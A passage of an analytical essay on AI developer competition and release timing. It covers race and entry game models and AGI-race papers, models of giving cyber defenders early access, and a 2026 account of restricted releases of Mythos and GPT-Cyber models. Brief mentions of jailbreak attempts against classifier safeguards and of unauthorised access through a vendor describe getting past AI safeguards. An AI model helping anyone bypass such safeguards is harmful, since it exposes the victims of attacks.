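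More similar technologies also make a race more likely, because a lead is worth more if the rival's technology turns out to be safe too and the rival enters the market. With a perfect test, this effect is modest when the risk is low. At a risk of 11%, moving from independent to perfectly correlated risks raises the chance that both technologies are safe from 79% to 89%, and raises $G$ from about 0.16 to 0.18.

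### Waiting for the rival to go first

A weaker test can lead to the opposite problem, which Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry. If the test catches only 75% of unsafe technologies, a release gives information that the test does not. When risks are perfectly correlated, one developer's release shows whether the other's technology is safe too. At a risk of 15%, the two developers would earn a total of 0.35 if at least one released early, but only 0.26 if both waited. Both still wait, because a developer that waits while its rival releases earns 0.255, while one that releases alone earns 0.095.

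At a slightly lower risk of 14%, one developer releases and the other watches. The watching developer earns more (0.258 against 0.202), but their combined earnings are the same as if both had released.

Choi and colleagues measure insufficient entry against what the two developers would do if they chose their first-period releases together, not against what a single developer would do. At a risk of 15%, a single developer with this test would also wait, and an unsafe technology would get past its test 25% of the time. Two developers run separate tests, and either can release after a clean result, so an unsafe technology reaches the public if either test misses it, which happens 44% of the time. The expected harm in the second period is $0.038D$ with one developer and $0.066D$ with two, even though nobody releases early in either case.

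Rivalry can also reduce harm in the same model. Suppose the first mover keeps only 51% of the market and the risk is 12.7%. A single developer releases at once because it gets the full benefit of what it learns (0.603 for releasing against 0.587 for waiting). With two developers, both wait, because each would get only about half of that benefit and could learn the same information by letting the other go first. Expected harm falls from $0.127D$ to $0.056D$. With a test of this quality, however, rivalry has this effect only if the first mover keeps less than about 54% of the market.

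### What happens as the risk rises

As the risk rises, the possible distortions appear in a fixed order. At first a race to the bottom can occur, then too little entry can occur, and finally nobody releases early and the developers would not want to even if they could coordinate. In the example with liability of 9, a 70% first-mover share and perfectly correlated risks, a race is possible at risks between 10% and about 13.5%, and too little entry is possible from there up to about 18%. Choi and colleagues work out the general case with liability equal to one period's profit, which puts the ranges much higher. If the first mover keeps 75% of the market, a race is possible between 50% and 60%, and too little entry is possible between 60% and 73%.

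Within each range, the distortion occurs only for some combinations of test quality and correlation. In the example, a race occurs only if the test catches more than about 85% of unsafe technologies, because only a good test makes waiting clearly better for both developers. The order also depends on the developers settling on the more profitable equilibrium when there are two. If they act on fear of missing out instead, races can also occur in the middle range.

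In the game by Choi and colleagues, each developer decides only once in the first period and cannot react to the other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can adjust their speed continuously. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities exceed it. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both firms race in the only equilibrium of the main kind the paper studies. At intermediate risk, they may either race or keep pace with safety knowledge, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

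The risk has to be considerable before the two firms would even prefer restraint. Suppose their profits grow by 30% a year when both race, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as the firms do. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, if the effective risk of disaster is at least 15% a year, keeping to the pace of safety knowledge is worth at least as much as racing. Such a disaster resembles the industry-wide backlash discussed earlier, in which both sellers suffer from misuse of either one's model. But a backlash that permanently ended both businesses seems much less likely than 15% a year, so this mechanism probably does little to restrain developers over ordinary misuse.

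### When early release is bad for society

Choi and colleagues find that society never does better with exactly one early release than with two. The second release provides more information without adding to total expected harm in the first period, because the two developers divide the market between them. This would not hold if a second product attracted additional misusers.

The remaining choice is between two early releases and none. Society is best off with none if the potential harm is large enough and the weight on the second period is below a certain limit. That limit is always above 1, and it is about 2.3 when risks are perfectly correlated and the test catches 75%. Above the limit, two early releases are better than none when the harm is very large. Waiting moves the harm that testing misses into the second period, and if that period counts heavily enough, this is worse than finding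 out early.

When the two periods count equally and the harm is large, any race to the bottom that lowers the developers' combined profit therefore hurts society too. By contrast, entry that is too low to maximize their combined profit may be good for society. In the example with a 15% risk, an early release would raise the developers' combined profit. It would also be better for society if total harm is 18, but if total harm is above about 20 and liability stays at 9, society is better off if both wait.

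### How far this applies to misuse

Choi and colleagues list malicious use among the risks that motivate their paper, but no one in their model intends harm. One way to apply their model to misuse is to read "unsafe" as meaning that attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards and do serious damage with it. The correlation then seems plausible, since a trick that defeats one developer's safeguards may well work on another's. Withdrawal also seems plausible for a hosted AI model.

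Liability is a more serious obstacle. Rivalry brings the release forward only if a developer would otherwise have waited. With a perfect test, a developer waits only if expected liability exceeds one period's expected revenue, or $\lambda L>1-\lambda$. At a risk of 5%, liability would have to be more than 19 times one period's revenue. If developers pay little or nothing for misuse, a monopolist releases at once, and a rival cannot make it release earlier. In that case, as with restrictions in the earlier example, the lack of liability is a bigger problem than the number of developers.

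The game's assumption that one period of use reveals the danger is also doubtful for misuse. People would quickly notice an attack on a power grid, but fraud can go on for months before anyone connects it to a particular model. Much of the evidence is also in the developer's own logs, where rivals can't see it. If rivals learn less from each other's releases, they have less reason to wait for each other, so competition probably delays release less often when the danger is misuse than it does in the game. A safe model in the game does no harm, but a widely used model will always have some misusers, so releasing it early brings some misuse forward even when the release goes well.

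A developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are open, so Choi and colleagues note that the release has no informational value for the developer, which can't act on what it learns. Under their formulas, with liability of 9 and a test that catches 75%, a single developer should release at once only if the risk is below about 6%, compared with 13% if it can withdraw the model. The 6% limit assumes that the developer pays for the harm in both periods. If it escapes liability for the second period, it still releases at any risk below 13%, although society's limit (with total harm of 18 per period and consumer surplus of 1) has fallen to 6%. So the gap between private and social incentives to publish weights can be large even without competition.

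### More than two developers

Choi and colleagues model only two developers, and the papers that allow for more mostly study dangers other than misuse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, for example, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they call "doom". In their model, having more firms makes development faster and less safe.

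They also find that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only below a critical market size. Above that size, the risk of doom is too high, but firms race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026) reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 10 to the winner, doom is worth $-100$ to every firm, and there is a 15% chance that whoever wins causes doom. Winning then has an expected value of $0.85\times10-0.15\times100=-6.5$, while staying out as another firm wins has an expected value of $-15$. Every firm would prefer that nobody won, but would rather win than let another firm win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which competition makes firms deploy as fast as possible even though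 they expect to lose by it.

When each firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. The risk of doom also rises if the market is above the critical size, but in a market with few firms it can fall, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety.

This reasoning applies to misuse only where developers share the harm. A developer that stays out of the market doesn't suffer when people use a rival's model for fraud, because the loss falls on the victims. A biological attack that killed people at random, or a law that shut down the whole industry, would be closer to the case that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider.

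Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the effect of additional developers, again for loss of control over AI and not for misuse. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Delay reduces the danger because safety research has more time to catch up. A laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

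$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $N$ is the number of laboratories, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value. If the laboratories could set a common pace, they would accept the delay whenever it lowered the hazard by $r$. The requirement is higher under competition for two reasons. Each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and each hopes to take the prize from the others.

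| Laboratories | Hazard reduction required for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to reach AI that surpasses top experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

With a common pace, the same period would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. The levels in the table are not forecasts, because Gan takes the 75% for three laboratories from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets $\kappa$ so that three competing laboratories spend half of their computing power on research. The direction of the results is more informative, but it also depends on an assumption that the total danger at a given pace stays the same however many laboratories there are. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, research spending may fall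 as more of them join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five laboratories.

Gan also finds that the race would end if every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, because nobody could get ahead. The same policy would also give attackers those findings. A measure that slows a race between developers can therefore increase the harm that users do, which is a good reason not to treat results about AGI races as results about misuse.

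*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that Qi labels preliminary and incomplete, analyzes when developers release their models and includes misuse among the harms of releasing too early. It assumes that a model gets better and safer the longer its developer works on it, and that the first to release takes a fixed share of the market, 70% in the main numerical example. In that example, a single developer would release at time 2.40 and the socially best time is 2.64, but with two developers the first release comes at 0.38. Rivalry therefore accounts for almost 90% of the gap between the competitive date and the socially best one. By Qi's formula for harm, a release at 0.38 does more than 50 times as much damage as one at 2.40.

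There is some reason to doubt such a large effect. Qi states that both developers release at 0.38, but the preprint's payoffs imply that only one would, because a developer would earn about 0.15 by releasing at the same moment as its rival and about 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 and accepting 30% of the market. Qi also finds that release comes even earlier with more developers, but this depends on how the developers divide the market. Qi assumes that the first developer to release keeps 70% of the market however many rivals it has, so each rival's share shrinks as their number grows. The first release then moves from 0.38 with two developers to about 0.17 with three and 0.11 with four. If the first developer instead kept the same advantage over each rival, for example by selling 7 units for every 3 that each rival sold, the date would stay at 0.38 for any number of developers.

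Qi leaves out what developers could learn from a rival's release, which would give them a reason to wait. Qi also assumes that harm falls as the model improves. This is reasonable for errors and for safeguards that need more work, but less reasonable for misuse, because a more capable model is usually more useful to an attacker too. If the extra development time goes into capability instead of safeguards, a later release may do more harm than an early one.

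## Giving defenders the model before attackers

A delay can also reduce harm without any change to the AI model, if defenders can use the model while attackers can't. This matters most in cybersecurity, where a model that finds a flaw in a program can help an attacker exploit it or the program's maker repair it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more, and the balance depends partly on choices about access.

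Software makers already get a head start through responsible disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and usually waits 90 days before publishing it, so that the maker can write a patch (a repair that users install). Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues explain in *The Oracle's Gambit* that this works only if attackers don't find the flaw themselves first and can't quickly turn a published patch into an attack. AI weakens both conditions. Anyone with a capable model can rediscover a flaw with little effort, and the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has dropped from days or weeks to hours. Landolt and colleagues therefore study a head start with the AI model itself, called the defensive window, during which selected defenders have the model and attackers do not.

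### A contest over software flaws

The players in the game are a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and commits to a release policy. It can give both sides the new AI model at the same time, give it to the defender now and to the attacker some weeks later, or withhold it from both.

The defender and the attacker then play 48 weekly rounds. To close a flaw, the defender has to find it, then write, test and ship a patch. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit (a working method of attack). Each side attempts one step a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model it has. After the defender ships a patch, about 11% of users install it each week, so full protection takes another nine weeks. Shipping the patch also helps the attacker, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to locate the flaw. An attacker with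 an exploit can strike every week, and the damage is proportional to the share of users who haven't installed the patch.

Landolt and colleagues solve this contest backwards from the last round, so that each side plays as well as it can at every point. They then look for the policy that gives the laboratory the highest payoff,

$$U_{\text{lab}} = u_{\text{def}} - c\,\ell,$$

where $u_{\text{def}}$ is the defender's welfare (a negative number, since the defender can only lose), $c$ is the cost of one week's delay and $\ell$ is the number of weeks for which attackers go without the new AI model.

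Average waiting times show why the two sides are treated differently. If a step succeeds with probability $\kappa_i$ each week, it takes $1/\kappa_i$ weeks on average, and a sequence of steps takes $\sum_i 1/\kappa_i$. With Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an attacker has an estimated 31% chance each week of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of building an exploit, so the two steps take about 7.1 weeks on average. The table compares the three policies when the older model is Claude Opus 4.6 and the new one is Mythos Preview. It leaves out attacks built by studying patches and assumes that the window lasts until the attacker has finished.

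| Policy | Attacker's time to an exploit | Defender's time to a shipped patch | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides get the new model | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Neither side gets it | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Only the defender gets it | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

A public release speeds up the attacker by more than four weeks and the defender by three. Withholding the AI model from everyone also leaves the attacker ahead. The defender gets ahead only when it has better access than the attacker, so Landolt and colleagues conclude that the difference in access matters more than the level of access both sides share.

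They attribute the attacker's lead to the defender's longer list of steps, but their own estimates suggest this is only part of the explanation. With GPT-4o, the oldest AI model they consider, the same formula gives about 39 weeks for the attacker and 35 for the defender, so the defender was ahead even with equal access. The defender fell behind because the estimated chance of building an exploit rose 6.5-fold between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, while the chances of writing and testing a patch only slightly more than tripled. An AI model that improved mainly at writing and testing patches might well help defenders even if everybody got it on the same day.

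### What the calibration supports

Nobody has measured these weekly success rates. Landolt and colleagues estimated them for five AI models by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, who worked from benchmark results and the developers' own documentation. The installation rate has a firmer basis in industry data, which show that software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a known flaw.

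Under public release, attack frequency in the game rises from 0.27 when both sides have GPT-4o to 0.34 when both have Mythos Preview. The defender's welfare hardly changes (from −13.79 to −13.22, where 1 is the damage from one week's attack on entirely unpatched users). If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, attack frequency falls to 0.26 and the defender's welfare improves to −9.47.

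Delaying public release causes losses that grow each week, so the laboratory has to choose how long to give defenders early access. For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the best window is 24 weeks. Compared with public release, it lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48. The assumed loss from delay is 0.05 a week, or 1.2 in total, which leaves the laboratory a net gain of about 2.3. With only one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks, presumably because a defender who can take only one step a week needs less time to deal with one flaw than two. Anthropic followed a similar policy with Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview and helped Mozilla repair 271 flaws in Firefox.

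To test how much the results depend on the estimated rates, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 sets of rates for each step up the ladder of AI models and solved the one-flaw game for each set. The spread of the rates matched the disagreement among the five simulated experts.

| New model (older model) | Draws in which defenders should get it first | Median window | Attacks averted, compared with public release |
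|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

The last row doesn't show a 95% chance that early access for defenders is the right policy. All five experts were the same AI model in different roles, so they probably shared its errors, and their disagreement may understate the real uncertainty. The draws also don't vary the structure of the game, in which the defender can always see how far the attacker has got, as no real defender can. Landolt and colleagues say that their calibration identifies a strategy but doesn't give a precise duration. Giving defenders access first does seem fairly robust, since it stays the best option over the whole range of delay costs they examine.

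A more important assumption for competition is that the payoff formula counts all of the defender's welfare as the laboratory's own. If the laboratory received less than about a third of the benefit, a 24-week window would leave it worse off than public release, although a shorter window might still leave it better off. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory's private choice can fall short of what is best for society, and they leave the remedy to future work.

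### How hard defenders work during the window

Early access helps only if defenders use it. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans models a bank that repairs the flaws it finds in its own software and an attacker who needs to find only one to break in. Early access lets the bank remove flaws before any attack begins. How hard the bank searches depends on liability, which Gans places on the bank rather than the AI developer.

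Gans shows that making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it, even with a window, because the attacker reacts. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws soon has a reason to hurry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach does $100 million of harm and that moving from half to full liability makes the bank spend $3 million more on searching. If the attacker behaved the same, the chance of a breach would fall from 10% to 5%, preventing $5 million of expected harm. But if the attacker speeds up and the chance falls only to 8%, the extra $3 million prevents just $2 million of expected harm.

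The attacker can't hurry until it has the AI model, so a longer window lets the bank do more of its work before the attacker can respond. Gans finds that the best level of liability stays the same or rises as the window lengthens, and that full liability is best if the window is long enough. Gans derives this for a bank that starts with little exposure, so it may not carry over to an organisation whose old systems have many flaws.

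A long window also keeps the model from everyone else who could use it. When a policymaker chooses the window and the liability together, the best choice may be to withhold the model, stage access or release it immediately. The more valuable general access is, the stronger the case for a shorter window and weaker liability. Roughly, withholding makes sense if general release would do more harm than good even after the bank has prepared, and immediate release makes sense if even the first week of delay does more harm to users than it prevents in breaches. Staged access makes sense in the cases between them.

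Gans finds that if AI makes both the bank and the attacker better at finding flaws, staged access becomes the best policy in more circumstances, but the window need not get longer. This is plausible, since a bank that searches faster also finishes sooner. It also fits reasonably well with Landolt and colleagues' finding that the median window for Mythos Preview is about half as long as the one for o4-mini.

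### Who gets early access

In practice, a developer giving defenders early access has to pick some and leave out others, and it is likely to pick large, well-known organisations. Each paper instead assumes a single defender, so early access protects everybody. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that only about fifty organisations running critical infrastructure could use Mythos in its first two months. Smaller companies often can't afford good security and are more likely to suffer attacks, and CSIS expects AI to widen the gap between them and larger companies. GARP, an association of risk managers, reported concern about access among banks of all sizes. It also quoted Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, as saying at the end of May that British banks had not yet worked out how to get access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points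 out that independent researchers who hunt for flaws in other people's software were also shut out.

How much exclusion from early access hurts a defender depends on whose software it runs. A small clinic that uses a common browser benefits when the browser's maker gets early access, because the clinic receives the patches too. It has to install them quickly, because attackers can use each patch to find the flaw it fixes. A regional bank that runs its own payment system gets no such benefit. During the early-access period, neither the bank nor its attackers have the new AI model. They then get it on the same day, so the bank has no head start.

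The excluded bank may even be worse off than if nobody had received early access. If a large bank has repaired its systems, criminals who don't mind which bank they target will probably turn to the smaller, excluded one. Part of the harm that the window prevents at selected organisations then occurs elsewhere. Neither game can model this effect, because it requires at least two defenders, and Landolt and colleagues list differences among defenders as a feature still to be added. A bank that can tell its customers it has the best protection also gains a commercial advantage that its competitors can't buy.

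R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, argues from the same concern for getting these tools to defenders quickly, because banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable while they wait. This is a good argument against limiting access to a few organisations for a long time, but a weaker one for immediate public release, which would equip attackers too. A developer could instead start with the makers of widely used software, whose fixes reach all of its users, and then give smaller organisations access in stages.

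Admitting more organisations also raises the chance that one of them leaks access to attackers. Suppose, as a guess for illustration, that each organisation has a 0.2% chance of such a leak per month. The chance of at least one leak in a month is then about 10% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 500. A single leak ends the head start for all defenders, even if the developer notices it and closes the account a few weeks later, because the attackers may already have found what they wanted.

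### When a rival ends the window

A competing developer can also end the window by releasing a comparable AI model to everyone. Neither paper analyses this, though Landolt and colleagues name competition between laboratories as a possible extension. Gans includes competing providers in a later paper, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026). Gans finds that strong competition tempts individual providers to remove safeguards when liability is too low, much as in the earlier example with two identical sellers. But that paper is mainly about prices, liability and safeguards, so the effect of a rival on the length of the window has to be worked out separately.

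If the developer knew the rival's release date, it would never wait beyond that date, because attackers would already have what they needed from the rival's model and further delay would only cost money. A rival release due after the developer's own planned date would not affect the developer's plan.

In an example with invented figures, one month of exclusive access for defenders prevents $50 million of harm, a second month $30 million, a third $15 million and a fourth $5 million. The benefit shrinks because defenders repair the worst flaws first. Each month of delay costs the developer $10 million in sales. A developer that has to pay for all the harm and has no rival will wait three months, which prevents $95 million of harm.

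Now suppose that at the start of each month there is a one-in-three chance that a rival releases a comparable AI model to everyone, in which case the developer immediately releases its own. This risk alone doesn't change the developer's plan. If the rival releases its model, the developer loses that month's protection but also avoids that month's cost of delay, so another month is still worth planning for whenever it would prevent more than $10 million of harm. But rival releases often cut the window short, so the expected amount of harm prevented falls to about $51 million.

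The plan does change if coming second is expensive. Suppose the developer loses $24 million of future business, its first-mover advantage, if the rival releases first. The value of planning one more month, in millions of dollars, is then

$$\tfrac23\,(b-10)-\tfrac13\times 24,$$

where $b$ is the part of the prevented harm that the developer would otherwise have borne. This comes to about 5 for the second month and −5 for the third, so the developer plans to wait two months instead of three.

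The table also shows a developer that bears only 40% of the harm, for example because its liability is limited.

| Situation | Developer bears all of the harm | Developer bears 40% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 3 months planned, $95 million prevented | 2 months planned, $80 million prevented |
| Possible rival, coming second costs nothing | 3 months planned, $51 million prevented | 2 months planned, $47 million prevented |
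| Possible rival, coming second costs $24 million | 2 months planned, $47 million prevented | No window, nothing prevented |

For the developer that bears all of the harm, nearly all of the loss comes from the rival's release rather than the developer's own impatience. The developer that bears 40% would wait two months without a rival, but opens no window with one. A developer with no rival opens a window if it bears at least 20% of the harm. If it could lose $24 million to this rival, that threshold rises to 44%. Rivalry therefore most disrupts the plans of a developer that has some reason to care about misuse, but not a strong one.

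The one-in-three chance depends partly on the developer's choice. While the leading developer holds back, a rival that releases to everyone has the strongest AI model on general sale, so a long window gives it more reason to rush. If the monthly chance rises to one in two, even the developer that bears all of the harm plans to wait only one month. Additional rivals have a similar effect, because one general release ends the window for everybody. With three rivals that each have an independent one-in-three chance of releasing each month, the window lasts beyond its first month only about 30% of the time.

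Defenders who think their head start may end early have more reason to repair the most dangerous flaws first and leave slow, thorough work for later. By Gans's reasoning, a shorter head start also weakens the case for making the bank pay for all of the harm, because more of the bank's effort takes place when the attacker can respond.

The 24-week window Landolt and colleagues calculate for Mythos Preview looks long compared with the actual gap between developers. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored close to Mythos Preview on cybersecurity benchmarks, within weeks of the Mythos announcement. It puts Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* cites a lag of four to seven months for the best open-weight models. By the averages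 above, a defender with Mythos Preview needs about ten weeks to ship a patch and another nine before all users have it. If attackers got a comparable model after five weeks, most of the flaws would still be open.

Attackers may get less use out of the rival's AI model even if its benchmark score is similar, because they need time to switch to it and a hosted service may refuse their requests or close their accounts. When the head start ends early, hospitals and small banks outside the selected group get a tool as good as the one their attackers have, a benefit the illustration leaves out.

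## How Anthropic and OpenAI released their strongest models in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave defenders special access to their models in 2026, while competing closely with each other. Their announcements include the date of each restriction and usually make clear who lifted it. They are less reliable about motives, since a company will normally explain holding something back with the reason that makes it look best.

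### The sequence of releases

On 7 April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Participants were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source programs. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

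At least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Just Security also mentions reports that the US government resisted a plan to admit another 70 organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) nevertheless announced about 150 new participants in more than 15 countries.

OpenAI made its own restricted offer a week after the Glasswing launch. GPT-5.4 was already on general sale, and OpenAI restricted only GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) offered it to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, as the top level of a programme that OpenAI was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals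 could prove their identity through an automated check. OpenAI wrote that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a criticism of Glasswing, although the announcement doesn't mention Anthropic.

GPT-5.5 followed on 23 April, again for the general public, and OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels of access with a published software flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 won't write an exploit for it. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 produces a working demonstration but won't run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber will do that too, because OpenAI meant it for people such as penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and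 not meant to be much more capable.

Anthropic had therefore restricted access to a more capable model, while OpenAI had sold its model to everyone but restricted the more permissive use of it. On 9 June, Anthropic adopted OpenAI's approach too, releasing the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to Glasswing participants as Claude Mythos 5. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request and pass those about cybersecurity, and most of those about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity block in Mythos 5.

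This was nine weeks after the Glasswing launch and one week after the expansion announcement. In that announcement, Anthropic had said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for general release. On 9 June it called its new safeguards robust enough. The more likely explanation is that Anthropic had set a higher standard in the earlier statement, when it asked for safeguards that were both strong and precise. It admitted that Fable 5's were stricter than ideal and sometimes stopped harmless requests. It is also possible that the last tests finished between the two statements.

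| Model | First users | What changed later | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, 7 April | About 150 more joined from 2 June, and users could move to Mythos 5 from 9 June | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted defenders, 14 April | GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in a limited preview on 7 May | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | Everyone, 9 June, with cyber requests blocked | Access stopped on 12 June and resumed on 1 July | US government |
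| Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing participants, 9 June | Access stopped on 12 June, resumed for some US organisations on 26 June, and widened in August and October | US government, then Anthropic in consultation with it |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners | Wide release some weeks later | US government |

The US government first intervened on 12 June, when an export-control order led Anthropic to disable both new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first (Constellation Research, *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*) and Fable 5, the public model, later (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, needed the Commerce Department's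 approval before releasing it widely.

From 21 August, Anthropic let business customers have its restricted model, Mythos 5, scan their code through a product called Claude Security. The customer receives a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but has no direct access to the model and so can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. That is probably true, but a list of flaws would also help an attacker who managed to scan someone else's program, so the protection depends partly on checking whose code it is. On 6 October, Anthropic opened three levels of verified access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Users on any paid plan could apply, according to its page on the *Cyber Verification Program*.

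### When the public got a comparable model

How close GPT-5.5 came to Mythos Preview depends on whether safeguards count. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London cites two tests of how well models write working exploits. On one, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. On the other, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 real flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. GPT-5.5's results were 71% and 76% of Mythos Preview's, and it was on public sale 16 days after the Glasswing launch.

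Ordinary customers couldn't use all of that ability, because the public GPT-5.5 blocks requests for exploits. Fable 5 made a Mythos-class model available to everyone on 9 June, but the classifiers restricted use of its hacking skills. Anthropic reported that over 1,000 hours of outside attempts had produced no universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the safeguards for many kinds of request. It also said that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Direct access to Mythos-level cyber abilities still required verification in October, 26 weeks after the launch, which is close to the 24-week head start in Landolt and colleagues' model. Attackers who could bypass the safeguards, or for whom GPT-5.5 was sufficient, had a much shorter wait.

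### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic?

Anthropic's restraint may have spread to OpenAI. The dates give this some support, since OpenAI's announcement came seven days after Anthropic's. Both companies also ended up with a restricted public model and a more permissive one for verified defenders. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) acknowledged that the move could look like "Anthropic envy", but reported that more careful releases were emerging across the industry.

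However, OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, two months before Glasswing. It already combined identity checks for individuals with more permissive models for a few organisations, and OpenAI had committed $10 million of free use to defensive work. Training GPT-5.4-Cyber must also have taken time, so OpenAI had probably started before 7 April. This timing doesn't completely rule out a reaction to Anthropic, because news of Mythos had leaked in March.

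In April, OpenAI loosened the restrictions on an existing model for selected users rather than holding back a stronger one. Nine days later, it released GPT-5.5 to everybody. A company copying Glasswing would have kept GPT-5.5 for defenders. OpenAI later held back GPT-5.6, but only because the government asked, and said that it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default.

There is about as much evidence that Anthropic copied OpenAI as the reverse. Anthropic started with a short list of organisations it had picked itself. By October it had a public model with some requests blocked, an application process and three levels of verified access, which is roughly what OpenAI had in May. Anthropic had already promised a verification programme in the Glasswing announcement, so it may have planned this from the start. The two companies also faced the same problem and might have arrived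 at similar solutions independently.

### Did restraint pay?

The other reading is that holding Mythos back cost Anthropic little, or even helped its business. Anthropic's own statements support it on three points.

Computing power was scarce. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that demand would be very high. It planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks, then charge subscribers extra for it until there was enough capacity. After the model returned in July, Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and would then need paid credits. Since Anthropic couldn't comfortably serve the public in June, it probably wouldn't have found it easier in April. Mythos Preview was also expensive. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model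 for general use* (2026) put Fable 5 at twice the price of the Opus models, and Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much as Fable 5.

But a shortage of capacity alone would not lead a company to choose browser makers and banks. Anthropic could have sold the available capacity at a high price to anyone who would pay, or put customers on a waiting list. Instead, it offered up to $100 million of free use, and if capacity was short, some of that use displaced paying customers. Capacity was still tight when Anthropic released Fable 5, so the shortage was evidently not enough to prevent a general release.

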